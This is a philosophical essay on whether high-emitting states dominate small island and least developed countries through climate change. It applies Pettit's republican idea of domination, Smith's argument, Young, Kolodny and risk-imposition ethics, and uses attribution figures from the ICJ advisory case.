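# Do high-emitting states dominate climate-vulnerable nations, and does the charge extend to frontier AI risk?

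## What does it mean to say that one country dominates another through climate change?

The charge of climate domination is that states with very large greenhouse gas emissions both harm the countries most exposed to climate change and have power over them, and that those countries have no effective way to hold the emitters accountable. Some philosophers defend this claim. Some governments of small islands and very poor countries have said something close to it at the United Nations and before the International Court of Justice, which gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations in 2025. Countries that build no frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) but would suffer in a catastrophe it caused may be able to make the same complaint.

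The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, agreed in 1992, is the treaty under which governments negotiate on climate. Its Annex I lists 42 developed countries, and 23 of them, the Annex II countries, have a formal duty to help pay for climate action in poorer ones. Small island developing states (SIDS) are a UN grouping of small island and low-lying coastal countries. Least developed countries (LDCs) are those the UN lists as the poorest and most economically fragile, and they negotiate on climate as a group. Some countries, including Tuvalu and Haiti, are both SIDS and LDCs. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which has 39 members, negotiates for the islands.

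### Who caused the warming

The Melanesian Spearhead Group (2024), a bloc of Pacific island states and New Caledonia's Kanak independence movement, told the court that just fourteen states plus the European Union had caused about 75% of the warming to date. The figure comes from an expert report by the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré. Lawyers for Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that led the case, asked for the report, according to the Tyndall Centre's *Attribution of observed global warming to countries*. The report is based on earlier research, led by Matthew Jones, that calculated how much each country's past emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide have raised the global temperature.

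The Republic of Vanuatu (2024) quotes Le Quéré's list in its written statement. The United States comes first, with 17.0% of the warming by 2022, followed by China (12.5%), the EU (10.3%), Russia (6.3%), Brazil (4.9%), India (4.7%) and Indonesia (3.7%). The full list has fifteen states besides the EU. Eight of the fifteen are developing countries (China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Argentina and Iran), so the Melanesian group's description of them as predominantly developed states of the global North doesn't fit the count. It fits the shares of warming better, since the developed states and the EU account for about 43 percentage points of the total and the developing states for about 31.

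Vanuatu had an obvious interest in the result. But Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026) report much the same warming figures for the leading emitters in *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries*, though they set out to show that people overrate the developed countries' share. This is not independent confirmation, because they use a later version of Jones's data. They put the small islands' share of warming at 0.7% between 1850 and 2024, and at the same figure counting only from 1990.

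The choice of measure matters much more for the least developed countries (LDCs). Vanuatu cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as finding that LDCs produced less than 0.4% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. Beynon and colleagues attribute 6.1% of the warming to them. Most of the gap comes from deforestation and other land-use changes, which are also the hardest emissions to estimate. The IPCC's margin of error for carbon dioxide from land use is 70% either way. So the islands can say that they did almost nothing to cause the problem by any measure. The LDCs as a group can say this about fossil fuels, but for their share of total warming they have to point out that it is spread across more than a billion people.

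The ranking of the large emitters depends on the period. The first two columns of the table below come from Beynon and colleagues. The last comes from Argus Media, which reported figures from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database.

| | Share of warming, 1850–2024 | Share of warming, 1990–2024 | Share of emissions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.7% | 12.8% | 11.1% |
| China | 13.0% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
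| European Union | 10.5% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Russia | 7.0% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| India | 4.8% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Indonesia | 3.3% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

Ranking countries by emissions per person changes the order again. In 2023 Russia emitted 19 tonnes per person, the United States 18 and China 11, according to Statista's *Total and per capita greenhouse gas emissions of selected countries and regions*. The IPCC's per-person averages for 2019 were 6.9 tonnes for the world, 4.6 for small island developing states and 1.7 for least developed countries. India's total emissions grew more in 2024 than any other country's, but its emissions per person remain below the world average, according to Mongabay India's *India recorded world's largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (2025).

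A single figure can also combine historical emissions and population. Evans (2026), in *World's biggest historic polluter*, divides each country's carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 by its present population, and finds the American figure is about 7 times China's and 25 times India's. Beynon and colleagues think this figure is a bad basis for deciding what each country should pay. If two countries had equal emissions per person, but one had a million people and the other a billion, treating them as equally responsible and charging them the same sum would make each person in the small country pay a thousand times more.

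These measures bear on different accusations, so there is no need to choose among them. Cumulative warming shows who did the damage, and emissions per person suggest who has used more than a fair share. Power depends on what a state can do from now on, so recent figures matter more for judging it. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* reports that China produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, and estimates that the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. That is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Britain caused 2.4% of the warming since 1850 but only 0.8% of the warming since 1990. It may owe a great deal and still have fairly little power over anyone's future climate through its own emissions.

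### Who suffers from it

Vanuatu has about 300,000 people and, according to its government, has produced less than 0.0004% of the world's cumulative emissions since 1962. Most people live by subsistence farming, and around nine in ten households grow vegetables. In 2015 Cyclone Pam killed 11 people, displaced 65,000 and caused damage equal to 64% of the country's GDP. In March 2023 the severe cyclones Judy and Kevin struck back to back, affecting about two thirds of the population.

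Vanuatu itself reports, however, that about 26 cyclones a decade have passed within 500 km since 1996, down from 36 a decade in the previous 25 years. The share that are severe rose from 45% to 57%, so the number of severe cyclones fell slightly, from about 16 a decade to about 15. Warming may well have made particular storms worse, but nobody can simply blame the high emitters for all of Cyclone Pam. The case based on sea level is stronger. The sea around Vanuatu has risen by 3.5 to 5 mm a year since 1993, against a global average of 3.1 mm, although on some islands the land is also sinking.

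### The kind master

These figures show damage and a very uneven distribution of its causes, but they don't show domination. The idea of domination comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that runs from ancient Rome through the English and American revolutions (it has nothing to do with the modern American party). In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known living exponent, credits the historian Quentin Skinner's work on Machiavelli and other republican writers, and counts Frank Lovett among the theorists whose work helped him refine the idea.

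Roman republicans started from the slave, whom they thought obviously unfree even if his master was kind, never gave an unwelcome order and never used the whip. Such a slave could go where he liked and do what he liked, but only for as long as the master allowed it. If freedom means that nobody interferes, it is hard to see why he is unfree. The Romans called his relationship with the master *dominatio*. Pettit sees the same relationship where the law lets an employer fire a worker at will, or gives a husband powers that his wife lacks, even if the employer or husband is decent and would rather not have the power.

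Pettit develops this view in response to Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. Hobbes held that a person is unfree only when something blocks what he actually wants to do. Berlin objected that, on this view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. He therefore held that freedom requires every option to be open, including those the person doesn't intend to take. Pettit adds that open options are not enough if someone else can close any of them at their own discretion.

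Domination is being subject to another's superior and unchecked power, whether or not that power is used. Power is unchecked when those under it cannot contest it, hold whoever has it to account, or bind it by shared rules. Freedom from such power is called non-domination, and republicans treat it as the central political value.

On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another only to the extent that it can interfere at its own discretion, with little difficulty or danger. Anything that makes interference harder or more dangerous therefore reduces the domination. Without this condition, domination would be far too common, since almost anyone could hurt almost anyone. Many navies could land on Vanuatu, for example, but an invader would face the law of war, sanctions and perhaps other navies. It is much less clear what a government would face for approving another coal plant.

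Pettit also requires the dominator to be an agent, whether a person or a corporate body. Poverty or sexist norms can put some people at the mercy of others, but in his account only those others dominate them. A cyclone that human activity did nothing to cause would limit what Vanuatu's people could do, but it would not dominate them. This requirement matters for the climate case because the damage reaches the islands through the weather and comes from many states at once.

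Pettit's theory is mostly about individuals within one society, but he also holds that peoples should enjoy non-domination in relation to one another and to multinational bodies. The term "domination" can therefore apply to states too.

### Four complaints from one island

People in a village on a low stretch of Vanuatu's coast could make four different complaints against high-emitting states, and a remedy that fully resolves one can leave the others unresolved.

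The plainest complaint is harm. Salt water ruins the gardens, a storm surge takes some of the houses, and the villagers are worse off than they would have been. Whoever did this should stop and make good the loss. Much of what Vanuatu asked the court to require follows this reasoning: deep cuts in emissions, then restitution where it is possible and compensation where it is not.

Suppose instead that the government builds a sea wall in time to save the gardens. If Vanuatu paid for the wall and the states that made it necessary gave nothing, the complaint is that the costs were divided unfairly, and the remedy is a better formula for dividing them. The dispute over measures directly affects that division. When Beynon asked dozens of colleagues and contacts, including some climate negotiators, virtually all thought that the 23 countries with a duty to provide climate finance had produced at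 least 60% of greenhouse gas emissions since 1850. The estimates that Beynon and colleagues compare range from 36% to 39%.

In Pettit's account, an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the person who has to choose. If the sea makes the village uninhabitable, its people lose the option of staying, even if the new site inland is drier, better built and paid for in full. Vanuatu's constitution guarantees land to its customary owners and their descendants, and people there see a particular tract of land as part of who they are. Compensation does not restore the option of staying, so the remedy is to keep the village habitable. It is debatable whether emissions count as interference, since emitters did not burn coal in order to displace the villagers, and Berlin counted only constraints that other people deliberately impose.

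Suppose that the high emitters cut emissions fast and pay for the wall, and the village stays where it is, but only because their present governments want this. The next governments could stop. The villagers have no loss to claim for, no unfair bill and no closed option, yet they are in the same position as the slave of the kind master. Faster cuts or more money would not resolve this complaint, because it is not about amounts. Vanuatu would need something it could use itself against a government that changed its mind, such as a binding rule or a court whose rulings are hard to ignore. Such a reversal is plausible. In January 2026 Evans reported that the United States, the largest historical emitter, had announced plans to leave the UN climate convention. The convention is a weak check because one government could decide this for itself, though there may be other checks.

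A remedy for domination can also leave the harm in place. A strong tribunal might permit some further emissions under rules that Vanuatu had helped to write and could enforce. The emitting states would then have to answer to the villagers, but the sea would keep rising for decades, and the villagers might still have claims for damage and for help with the wall.

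## Do high emitters hold unchecked power over vulnerable states?

The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith argues that high emitters hold unchecked power over vulnerable states. He wrote a chapter on international domination and emissions for *The ethics of climate governance* (2015). *Who May Geoengineer* (Smith, 2021) gives a shorter version of the argument, as a step towards a conclusion about who may deliberately cool the planet. Smith concedes that this version is sketchy, but its steps are clear enough to test.

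Smith counts power as dominating when it is both superior and arbitrary. Superiority is relative, so a weak agent may be safe from a strong one that cannot reach it. Superior power seldom comes from natural strength. A slave-owner had overseers, militias, property law, and neighbouring slave-owners who would back him. "Arbitrary" is the older republican word for unchecked. Smith's counterpart to the kind master is a dictator who reliably follows sound principles of justice. Her power is still arbitrary because she decides whether to keep following them.

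The argument then runs:

1. High emitters are less vulnerable to climate change than low emitters, and no plan to limit it can work without them. They therefore bargain from strength.
2. They are also richer and better armed, they have more influence over what other countries think acceptable, and they rank higher in global institutions.
3. No global election, legislature or court lets a small, weak or poor state hold them to account.
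4. So high emitters have superior power over low emitters, and that power is unchecked.

Smith needs the premise about accountability to show that inequality amounts to domination. He accepts that powerful states keep to international law when they regard it as binding, that other powerful states may press them to do so, and that activists have changed what governments are willing to be seen doing. But in all these cases, he says, the strong restrain themselves or one another. He takes the same view of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which he calls a "decision by the powerful for the weak" even on optimistic assumptions about how much warming it will prevent.

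The agreement's design supports him. *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (Stilz 2024) describes how each government declares every five years what it will contribute, experts review its reports, and a global stocktake compares progress with the goal. No government has a binding legal duty to achieve what it declared. The agreement has no mechanism to make governments comply and relies mostly on public pressure and shame.

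Smith would not accept shame as a check. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) allows that social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, are sometimes clearly enough to restrain the powerful. He thinks people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. But he has in mind fellow citizens who live under one legal system. Shame looks weaker between states, and the United States' announcement that it plans to leave the climate convention suggests that at least one large emitter can tolerate a good deal of it.

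Other republicans share Smith's low opinion of the international order, and he cites Cécile Laborde as one. Pettit has proposed that weaker states form blocs, and later that all states agree on a framework of multilateral rules. Linger (2017), in *Resisting the Global Leviathan*, uses Pettit's own reasoning about masters to object to the later proposal. A master who promises not to interfere could still do so, and rules that only the states themselves guarantee likewise leave the strong ones free to break them. Linger's objection strengthens Smith's premise, but Smith published before the International Court of Justice gave its opinion in 2025. His claim that no climate court could meaningfully constrain the powerful now depends partly on how much weight that non-binding opinion carries.

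### What a small state can offer

Smith gives no figures for the bargaining step, but a simple calculation can supply them. Vanuatu's government says the country has produced at most 0.0004% of the world's emissions since 1962. If a state's current share were the same, its emissions for a whole year would equal about two minutes of the world's. Ending them entirely would reduce global emissions by only that amount each year.

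A state that produces a tenth of the world's emissions, a little less than the American share, could eliminate at most about five weeks' worth of global emissions a year. It emits 25,000 times as much as the small state, so the same percentage cut does 25,000 times as much for the climate. Even a 1% cut by the large state does 250 times as much as the small state could do by ceasing to emit altogether.

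The small state has nothing to threaten with either. Doubling its emissions would add only another two minutes. The large state can threaten to carry on as it is, and it doesn't need to say so, because that will happen anyway if the talks fail. Even if small states pool their emissions, they probably have much less leverage than the large state. Small island developing states together caused about 0.7% of the warming. If their share of current emissions is similar, they have two and a half days a year to bargain with, about a fourteenth of what the large state has.

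The other half of Smith's premise is about how badly each side needs an agreement. The invented figures below show what climate damage and emissions cuts together cost each side, as a percentage of its national income.

| | No deal | Weak deal | Strong deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large emitter | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Small island state | 60 | 40 | 15 |

The emitter prefers the weak deal to no deal, and no deal to the strong deal. The island badly wants the strong deal. But if it holds out and the talks collapse, it ends up 20 points worse off than under the weak deal, while the emitter ends up only one point worse off. The emitter could even demand a concession in return for the weak deal, such as the island giving up any claim to compensation, and the island would do better to agree as long as the concession set it back less than 20 points. In *Climate Change and the Moral Significance of Historical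 Injustice*, Blomfield recalls the philosopher Henry Shue's 1992 warning that countries desperate for an agreement may have no better option than to accept "unconscionable terms".

The result depends on the emitter being fairly safe, or believing that it is. If its loss without a deal rose from 6 to 8, it would prefer the strong deal to no deal, so refusing would start to give the island some leverage. Smith's premise is therefore partly a forecast about damage in rich countries, and it could become less true as that damage grows.

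Small states do have formal power, since global environmental institutions now mostly work by consent and one government can hold up a text. Under the Paris Agreement, however, each government decides for itself how much to emit. A small state that blocks a text therefore doesn't reduce emissions, and it may delay an agreement that it needs more than the other parties do.

None of this shows that hard bargaining is domination. For Stilz, interference means deliberately imposing force or burdens so that the target acts on someone else's judgement, and an offer of a mutually beneficial exchange doesn't qualify. Whether a large state makes an ordinary offer when it promises to cut emissions in return for something depends on whether it is entitled to those emissions. If it isn't, the promise looks more like a demand for concessions to stop doing damage. We can't tell from the numbers which description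 is right, and Smith's short version doesn't address the question.

### Climate power or ordinary inequality

Much of Smith's second premise has nothing to do with the climate. The United States would still be richer and better armed than Vanuatu if it emitted nothing. Some countries also have one of his two sources of power without the other. Britain is rich, has nuclear weapons and holds a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but a climate plan could work without it. A critic could fairly say that Smith has described the power of strong states over weak ones and called the strong states high emitters.

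Smith's remarks on superior power suggest an answer, though he doesn't apply them in this way. He says isolation can protect a weak agent because the powerful cannot easily reach it. A village on a remote Pacific island had some of this protection from decisions made in Washington or Beijing about power stations and cars. Warming removes that protection because the climate connects states that might otherwise have had little to do with each other, without the weaker one's agreement.

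Megan Blomfield replies instead that ordinary inequality and climate vulnerability have a common history. She starts from the IPCC's account of disaster risk, in which a storm or flood becomes a disaster only when people or property are in its path (exposure) and are prone to suffer badly when it hits (vulnerability). Most arguments about historical responsibility are about who caused the physical event, but Blomfield focuses on who caused the vulnerability, much of which she attributes to colonial rule.

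She draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson and the political scientist James Robinson. They argue that colonial powers in much of Africa, Central America, the Caribbean and South Asia set up or took over institutions designed to move wealth out of the country. Local elites often kept these institutions after independence because they profited from them. They also had reason to resist industrialisation, which would have strengthened their rivals. On this account, the same process helped some countries industrialise, and so become high emitters, while leaving others poor and badly governed.

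The connection is more direct in the Pacific. Blomfield cites research by Jon Barnett and John Campbell, who found that colonial authorities reduced the variety of crops, introduced less resistant ones and turned land used for local food into plantations. Together with missionaries, they also encouraged traditionally inland communities to move from higher ground to the coast, so policy accounts for part of the islands' exposure to the sea.

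Blomfield (2016) treats high emissions as a symptom of a broader injustice in who controls the world's natural resources, which is harder to measure and repair than an emissions debt. In the earlier chapter, her leading example is the international resource privilege, under which whoever holds a territory by force can sell its oil or minerals and the world market treats the buyer as the owner. She worries that climate policy will extend this pattern. Payments to developing countries for protecting forests, for instance, may lead governments to take control of land from the people who live on it.

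This makes Smith's second premise more than a list of advantages that happen to go with high emissions. It also means that deep cuts in emissions could leave much of the power in place. But the history doesn't fully support the charge against today's high emitters. Britain and France ruled Vanuatu jointly until 1980, and neither is now among the largest emitters. China, the largest, never governed the islands. Blomfield accepts that the history can't show what each country owes, because the causes are too tangled and many of the people responsible are dead. She thinks that for now the best available rule may be to charge countries according to their ability to pay.

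The history of a power also doesn't show whether anyone can check it now. An island impoverished by an earthquake would be just as exposed to the emitters' decisions as one impoverished by a plantation company. Blomfield accepts a version of this, since she says that societies should deal with dangerous poverty whatever its origin. Her history does explain why the imbalance has lasted and why a treaty limited to emissions might reproduce it.

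### Why sovereignty doesn't settle it

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its political status and pursue its own development. Under what the political theorist Iris Marion Young called the non-interference model, a people has self-determination if outsiders leave its institutions alone. Vanuatu meets this standard because it is independent and no foreign government runs its ministries. The model also suits large emitters, because it gives outsiders no say over a coal plant in an emitter's own territory.

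In *Self-determination as non-domination*, Young (2005) argues that the non-interference model of self-determination fails wherever peoples affect each other and are unequal. The stronger party can then set the conditions under which the weaker one has to act, without giving it orders. In her example, American governments seldom interfere in Mexico's internal affairs, but decisions by the American government and American companies narrow the options of Mexico's government and many private actors there.

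Young would keep a presumption against interference and add duties to it. Outsiders who believe that a people's actions harm them may claim a right to negotiate over those actions. Peoples who affect one another should share an institution with procedures for settling such claims. Each should have equal status in it, and those with few resources should get enough support to take part properly.

Young was writing about indigenous peoples and about Palestine and Israel, where communities live side by side, but one of the ties she mentions is a shared natural environment, and peoples who live 10,000 kilometres apart share the atmosphere. If her reasoning extends that far, a large emitter that refuses to discuss its coal plants with Vanuatu is claiming more self-determination than it is entitled to. Her account thus gives Smith a reason why other states can properly complain about domestic energy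 policy. The climate talks only half meet the standard she sets. Every government has a seat, but the talks have no procedure for Vanuatu to bring a claim against a particular plant or policy and get a decision.

Young's idea of domination is looser than Pettit's, however. Pettit requires an agent who could interfere more or less at will, whereas in Young's Mexican example the pressure comes from a government and many private organisations, most of which have no policy towards Mexico. Her standard makes it easy to argue that high emitters dominate vulnerable states, but it also makes it easy to argue the same of many other relationships, including most trade between large and small economies.

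Young's wider programme might not appeal to the islands either. She distrusts nationalism and sovereignty, and wants self-governing communities to share power in a loose federation. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* argues that her rejection of nationalism is untenable. Statehood gives a country of 300,000 people a seat in the negotiations and the standing to address an international court, and it would be odd to give these up now.

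### A state or its people

Some philosophers doubt that a state can be wronged by being dominated. When salt water ruins a garden in Vanuatu, the loss falls on the people who depend on it, not on the government. Charles Beitz objected that states lack the unity of consciousness and the rational will that make up a person's identity, which raises the question of why their independence should matter in the way a person's does.

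Stilz agrees that states are not persons, but replies that a people's claim to govern itself comes from its members, each of whom has an interest in not being coerced in ways that bear no relation to their own judgements and priorities. Pettit is also willing to assume that the domination of a group matters because of what it does to the individuals in it. In an earlier book, which Linger quotes, he wrote that an outside agency that dominates a democratic state also dominates its citizens, because whatever limits the state limits what they can decide together.

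The reply works as long as the government represents its people. In a country where a ruling clique sells timber and keeps the money, more bargaining power in climate negotiations may do nothing for the villagers, and the clique may dominate them more closely than any foreign emitter does. Young similarly objects that the non-interference model protects governments that oppress their own minorities. So a vulnerable state that accuses high emitters of domination is assuming, without saying so, that it represents its own people.

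A state can also have power over people in other countries without having power over their governments. Linger's example is a country that closes its borders to all Muslims. The policy coerces no particular government, but it controls the lives of people in many countries. Climate displacement could create the same situation. If a high emitter alone decides whether families from a submerged village may settle on its territory, it has power over those families even if their government got everything it asked for in the climate talks.

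States can therefore suffer domination in a secondary sense, which is enough for the government of a reasonably democratic country such as Vanuatu to complain of domination. But giving the government more power would not necessarily resolve the complaint.

### When could-be coalitions count

Smith treats "high emitters" as a single dominator. They are about fifteen states and the European Union, and they disagree about nearly everything in climate policy, including who should cut emissions first. Republican theorists have struggled, for other reasons, with whether such a collection can dominate anyone.

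In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave on her own, but any two could do it together. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave depends on the goodwill of those two, since either could change her mind. Simpson argues that the masters would still dominate the slave even if all three were kind, because he would still be wise to stay in their favor and only their own wills would hold them back.

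But everybody lives among people who could gang up on them. If potential gangs dominate, then nobody is free in the republican sense, including presidents and generals. Simpson thinks Pettit can't avoid this conclusion by denying that unorganised people hold power together, because Pettit relies on the same sort of power, ordinary citizens' capacity to resist, to keep governments in check. If citizens have this power against the state, they also have it against any one of their neighbours. Simpson concludes that people have to rely on each other's virtue after all.

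Niko Kolodny has pressed a similar objection, and Pettit answers both men in his 2026 paper. Pettit distinguishes cases where it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you from cases where it is possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. You are now under someone's power only in the first case. In the second, you face a risk to worry about in proportion to its likelihood. Pettit allows that a group can dominate without any formal organisation, but its members have to know that they would have each other's support. In his example, hostile racists who fill a café dominate a newcomer if each of them knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to leave.

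This reply is reasonable, and anyone who accuses high emitters of domination needs something like it. Without it, the charge is true but useless, because a coalition of other countries could blockade the United States and so would dominate it too. But the reply creates a difficulty for Smith, because the high emitters have no common plan to flood Vanuatu and none of them relies on the others' support to do so. They look more like strangers who happen to be on the same street than like the customers in the café.

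No single government has the power to decide whether warming passes 1.5°C, which counts against the idea that each high emitter dominates vulnerable states separately. Simpson discusses a test, taken from Kolodny, for whether one agent has power over another. We hold everyone else's will fixed and ask what that agent could do by choosing differently. If a state with a tenth of global emissions stopped emitting today and the rest carried on, the 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide left before 1.5°C would last about five months longer. If China stopped, they would last about a year and a half longer.

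The charge against each large emitter separately still holds in a weaker form. Warming does damage below 1.5°C too, and each emitter can choose to make the sea somewhat higher or lower. Each also has bargaining power of its own, since it can refuse to cut its own tenth of emissions whatever the others do. Its power also grows as the others cut theirs. If every other country stopped emitting, a state that now produces a tenth of emissions would take more than 35 years to use up the 150 billion tonnes, and it alone would decide whether to do so. It would then resemble the single master who can change what happens to the slave by changing his mind.

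So "high emitters dominate vulnerable states" is best read as a claim about several states, each with a different amount of power, rather than about a single dominator, as Smith has it. Simpson's alternative, reliance on the virtue of the powerful, fairly describes the islands' current position and offers them little comfort.

### Power and standing

Kolodny's deeper objection is that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery and similar relationships. He thinks the problem is inferiority, meaning that one person ranks below another in a social hierarchy. Someone can be inferior because another person has power over them, but also because they have less influence than others over third parties or get less respect for no good reason. The people involved must also register the ranking in some way, for instance when the stronger party endorses the arrangement or the weaker one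 submits to it.

Some of what Smith lists fits this description rather well. He says that high emitters have greater informal status in global institutions, which means their calls are more likely to be returned. A minister from a small island who has to wait in a corridor while larger countries settle the text of an agreement is slighted, regardless of how much the sea rises.

Kolodny's own theory can't simply be applied to this case, though. He holds that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior in the relevant sense. Ranking a person below a collective body is, on his view, a kind of category mistake, so a villager can't be inferior to the United States. He also requires a genuine relationship in which the parties interact, and a villager in Vanuatu and a motorist in Texas hardly have one. He accepts that a state can dominate people and that subjection to alien power may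 be objectionable, but he thinks inferiority is the more serious complaint.

Pettit replies that a slave's main grievance is surely his vulnerability to the master, and that low rank tends to follow once everyone knows about the master's power. He adds that someone can be under another's power without knowing it, and on learning of it will recognise that he was badly placed all along. Kolodny's account can't accommodate this case, because it requires someone to have noticed the power. This matters for climate change because a farmer who has never heard of greenhouse gases can't feel inferior to those who emit them, but their decisions still affect whether she can stay on her land.

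This answers the charge of having misread the tradition. It doesn't show that power is a worse evil than inferiority, and Pettit hardly claims that it does. He says only that slavery and caste are wrong for many reasons and that the two theories identify different ones. In the climate case, we can compare two partial remedies. Under the first, the large emitters treat Vanuatu's ministers with perfect courtesy and consult them first on every text, but keep all decisions about emissions to themselves. Under the second, the emitters are as rude as ever, but Vanuatu gains an enforceable right to challenge those decisions. Most islanders would presumably choose the second. That favours Pettit here, though it may only show how much they stand to lose from the emissions themselves.

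### China and India

The largest and third-largest emitters don't fit Smith's apparent assumption that high emitters are rich and low emitters poor. Pettit's paper says that an agent doesn't have the power to interfere unless it knows it has the means. The British mine-owners of 1850 had no idea that coal would raise the Pacific, so their emissions can't have given anyone dominating power at the time, though they may count towards a debt. This is a further reason to judge power by present emissions, and so to give more attention to those two emitters.

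By that measure China meets all of Smith's conditions. It produces nearly 30% of the world's emissions, so no plan can work without it. It has one of the two largest economies, a powerful military and a permanent seat on the Security Council, and Vanuatu can't vote out the Chinese government any more than the American one. China can hold this power even though the climate convention doesn't put it among the countries with a duty to pay, because that classification is about how costs are shared.

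India's 8.3% share of emissions makes it almost as indispensable to an agreement as the United States. But its emissions per person are below the world average, and poverty is one of the main causes of vulnerability in the IPCC account that Blomfield uses. India therefore needs an agreement more than richer emitters do. In the invented table above, its costs and bargaining strength would both fall between the two rows.

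Smith says that people in developing countries are plausibly justified in emitting to escape dire poverty. That justification doesn't prevent India from dominating other states, because good reasons for using a power don't make it accountable, as Smith's own example of the well-meaning dictator shows. If India alone decides how much coal to burn, Vanuatu depends on that decision however strong India's reasons are. The justification does affect what India should do about its power. India might owe the islands a hearing, and some rule that both sides helped to make, without owing them the same cuts as the United States. It could also bring much of the islands' complaint itself against the two larger emitters.

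## Is exposing a country to climate harm itself domination?

Smith's argument is about a general imbalance in which high emitters are richer, better armed and harder to do without. It leaves open whether emitting is itself a form of domination. Suppose an emitter had no navy, no great wealth and no seat on the Security Council, but its power stations still raised the chance that a storm would flood a village in Vanuatu. If the villagers could still complain of domination, their complaint would be about emissions and not only about strong states.

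A theory from the ethics of risk fits this case. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that imposing a risk on people can amount to dominating them. Imposing a risk means creating or raising the chance that something bad happens to someone else, whether or not it happens.

The argument starts from two news stories. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. Some slashed tyres, and others threw rocks or waved guns. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. In March 2020 cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them, without warning, into rooms that people with the coronavirus had used. Amazon had meanwhile taken care to inform and protect its technology and finance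 staff.

The boy was unhurt, and a cleaner at Citigroup who told a similar story did not catch the virus. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the companies wronged both of them anyway, and ask what the wrong was.

### What four other accounts leave out

Philosophers had already proposed several answers. Aaron James says that people have an interest in avoiding risks they can't personally control. Rahul Kumar, a contractualist, appeals to what people can reasonably expect of one another. On his view, a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian by failing to keep the risk within limits she could accept. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying traps in her path, because both leave her fewer safe options and so less autonomy. Maria Paola Ferretti also focuses on lost options, but treats them as a loss of negative freedom, which is the absence of external obstacles.

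Maheshwari and Nyholm find all four accounts incomplete in much the same way. James notices that the person at risk lacks control, but says little about the person who has it. Kumar says the drunk driver takes the pedestrian's life in his hands, but doesn't use that fact to explain why the driver wrongs the pedestrian. Oberdiek says the person imposing a risk wrongly presumes authority over other people's lives, but the cleaners' employers didn't have to presume that authority because they really had it. Ferretti counts the options people have, and that count is the same no matter who took options away.

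They offer their account as an addition to these four, and that description fits the islands' case, since a villager in Vanuatu could use any of the four to complain about a higher risk of flooding. James comes closest to the complaint about power, because he would give people a suitable chance to control their own exposure.

On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, imposing a risk on people dominates them when their safety depends on someone who can impose the risk at will and with impunity. "At will" means the imposer can start whenever it likes, and "with impunity" means it faces no significant penalty or difficulty and needn't justify itself to anyone. The Arizona tests fit both conditions. The companies had moved there from states such as California to escape stricter regulation, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

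They also list three features of dominating risks: a difference in power, dependency, and arbitrariness. Dependency is greater when it is harder to get away. A swimming coach exposes a pupil to some danger, but the pupil is less dependent because they can find another coach.

Domination doesn't require a difference in power. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that two drunk drivers on the same road can dominate each other, because each puts the other's life at risk. By the same reasoning, the United States and China dominate each other through their emissions, since each makes floods and heatwaves more likely in the other. Vanuatu is worse off than either because it can't impose a comparable risk in return.

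Maheshwari and Nyholm don't apply this to climate change, but they do say it should extend to institutions and to risks that arise from the uncoordinated actions of many people.

### Leaving against one's will

Langer's doctoral dissertation, *Collective Domination* (2020), applies a Kantian idea of domination directly to climate change. Kant defined freedom as independence from being constrained by another's choice. Without common institutions, the strong can impose their will on the weak, even when they sincerely believe they are doing right. Kant therefore thought that people who can't avoid affecting one another have a duty to set up a shared legal order.

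According to Langer, one agent dominates another if it is in a position to change the other's options, the change is of a morally relevant kind, and it can decide on its own whether to make the change. He thinks climate change plainly meets the first and third conditions. Industrialisation put some countries in a position to alter everyone's climate, and no international institution effectively regulates what they emit.

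The second condition is harder, because a change is relevant when one will prevails over another, and nobody uses physical force against the islanders. Langer's answer is displacement. He describes a family in Vietnam's Mekong Delta whose land is turning salty. The river has already taken a neighbour's house and theirs is next, so they decide to leave. They weighed their options and chose to go, so it isn't obvious what "forced" means when people naturally say that climate change forced them out.

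His example is a robbery. Before the robber appears, the victim has two separate choices. Keeping her money is worth +10 to her and giving it away −10, while living is worth +1,000 and dying −1,000. The robber's threat ties the choices together. Keeping the money now means dying, for a total of −990, and handing it over means living, for +990. Given that choice, she hands it over willingly. But she also acts against her will, in the sense that she would rather have the two choices separate and only the robber prevents that.

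Rising water ties the family's choices together in the same way, because staying home now comes with ruin. For Langer, though, people must have created the tie. Someone who has to walk because humans can't fly may wish the world were different, but nobody's will is stopping her. So a purely natural flood wouldn't force the family out in his sense, even if it did the same damage.

Langer concedes that the evidence on actual displacement is uncertain. Forecasts from around 2000 of 150 to 200 million climate refugees by 2050 have met growing scepticism, and researchers now think that most people move for several reasons at once. His argument doesn't depend heavily on this evidence, because his first condition requires only that emitters be in a position to displace people. He concludes only that the parties need institutions in which to decide together which emissions are wrong, since showing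 that emitters dominate doesn't settle that question.

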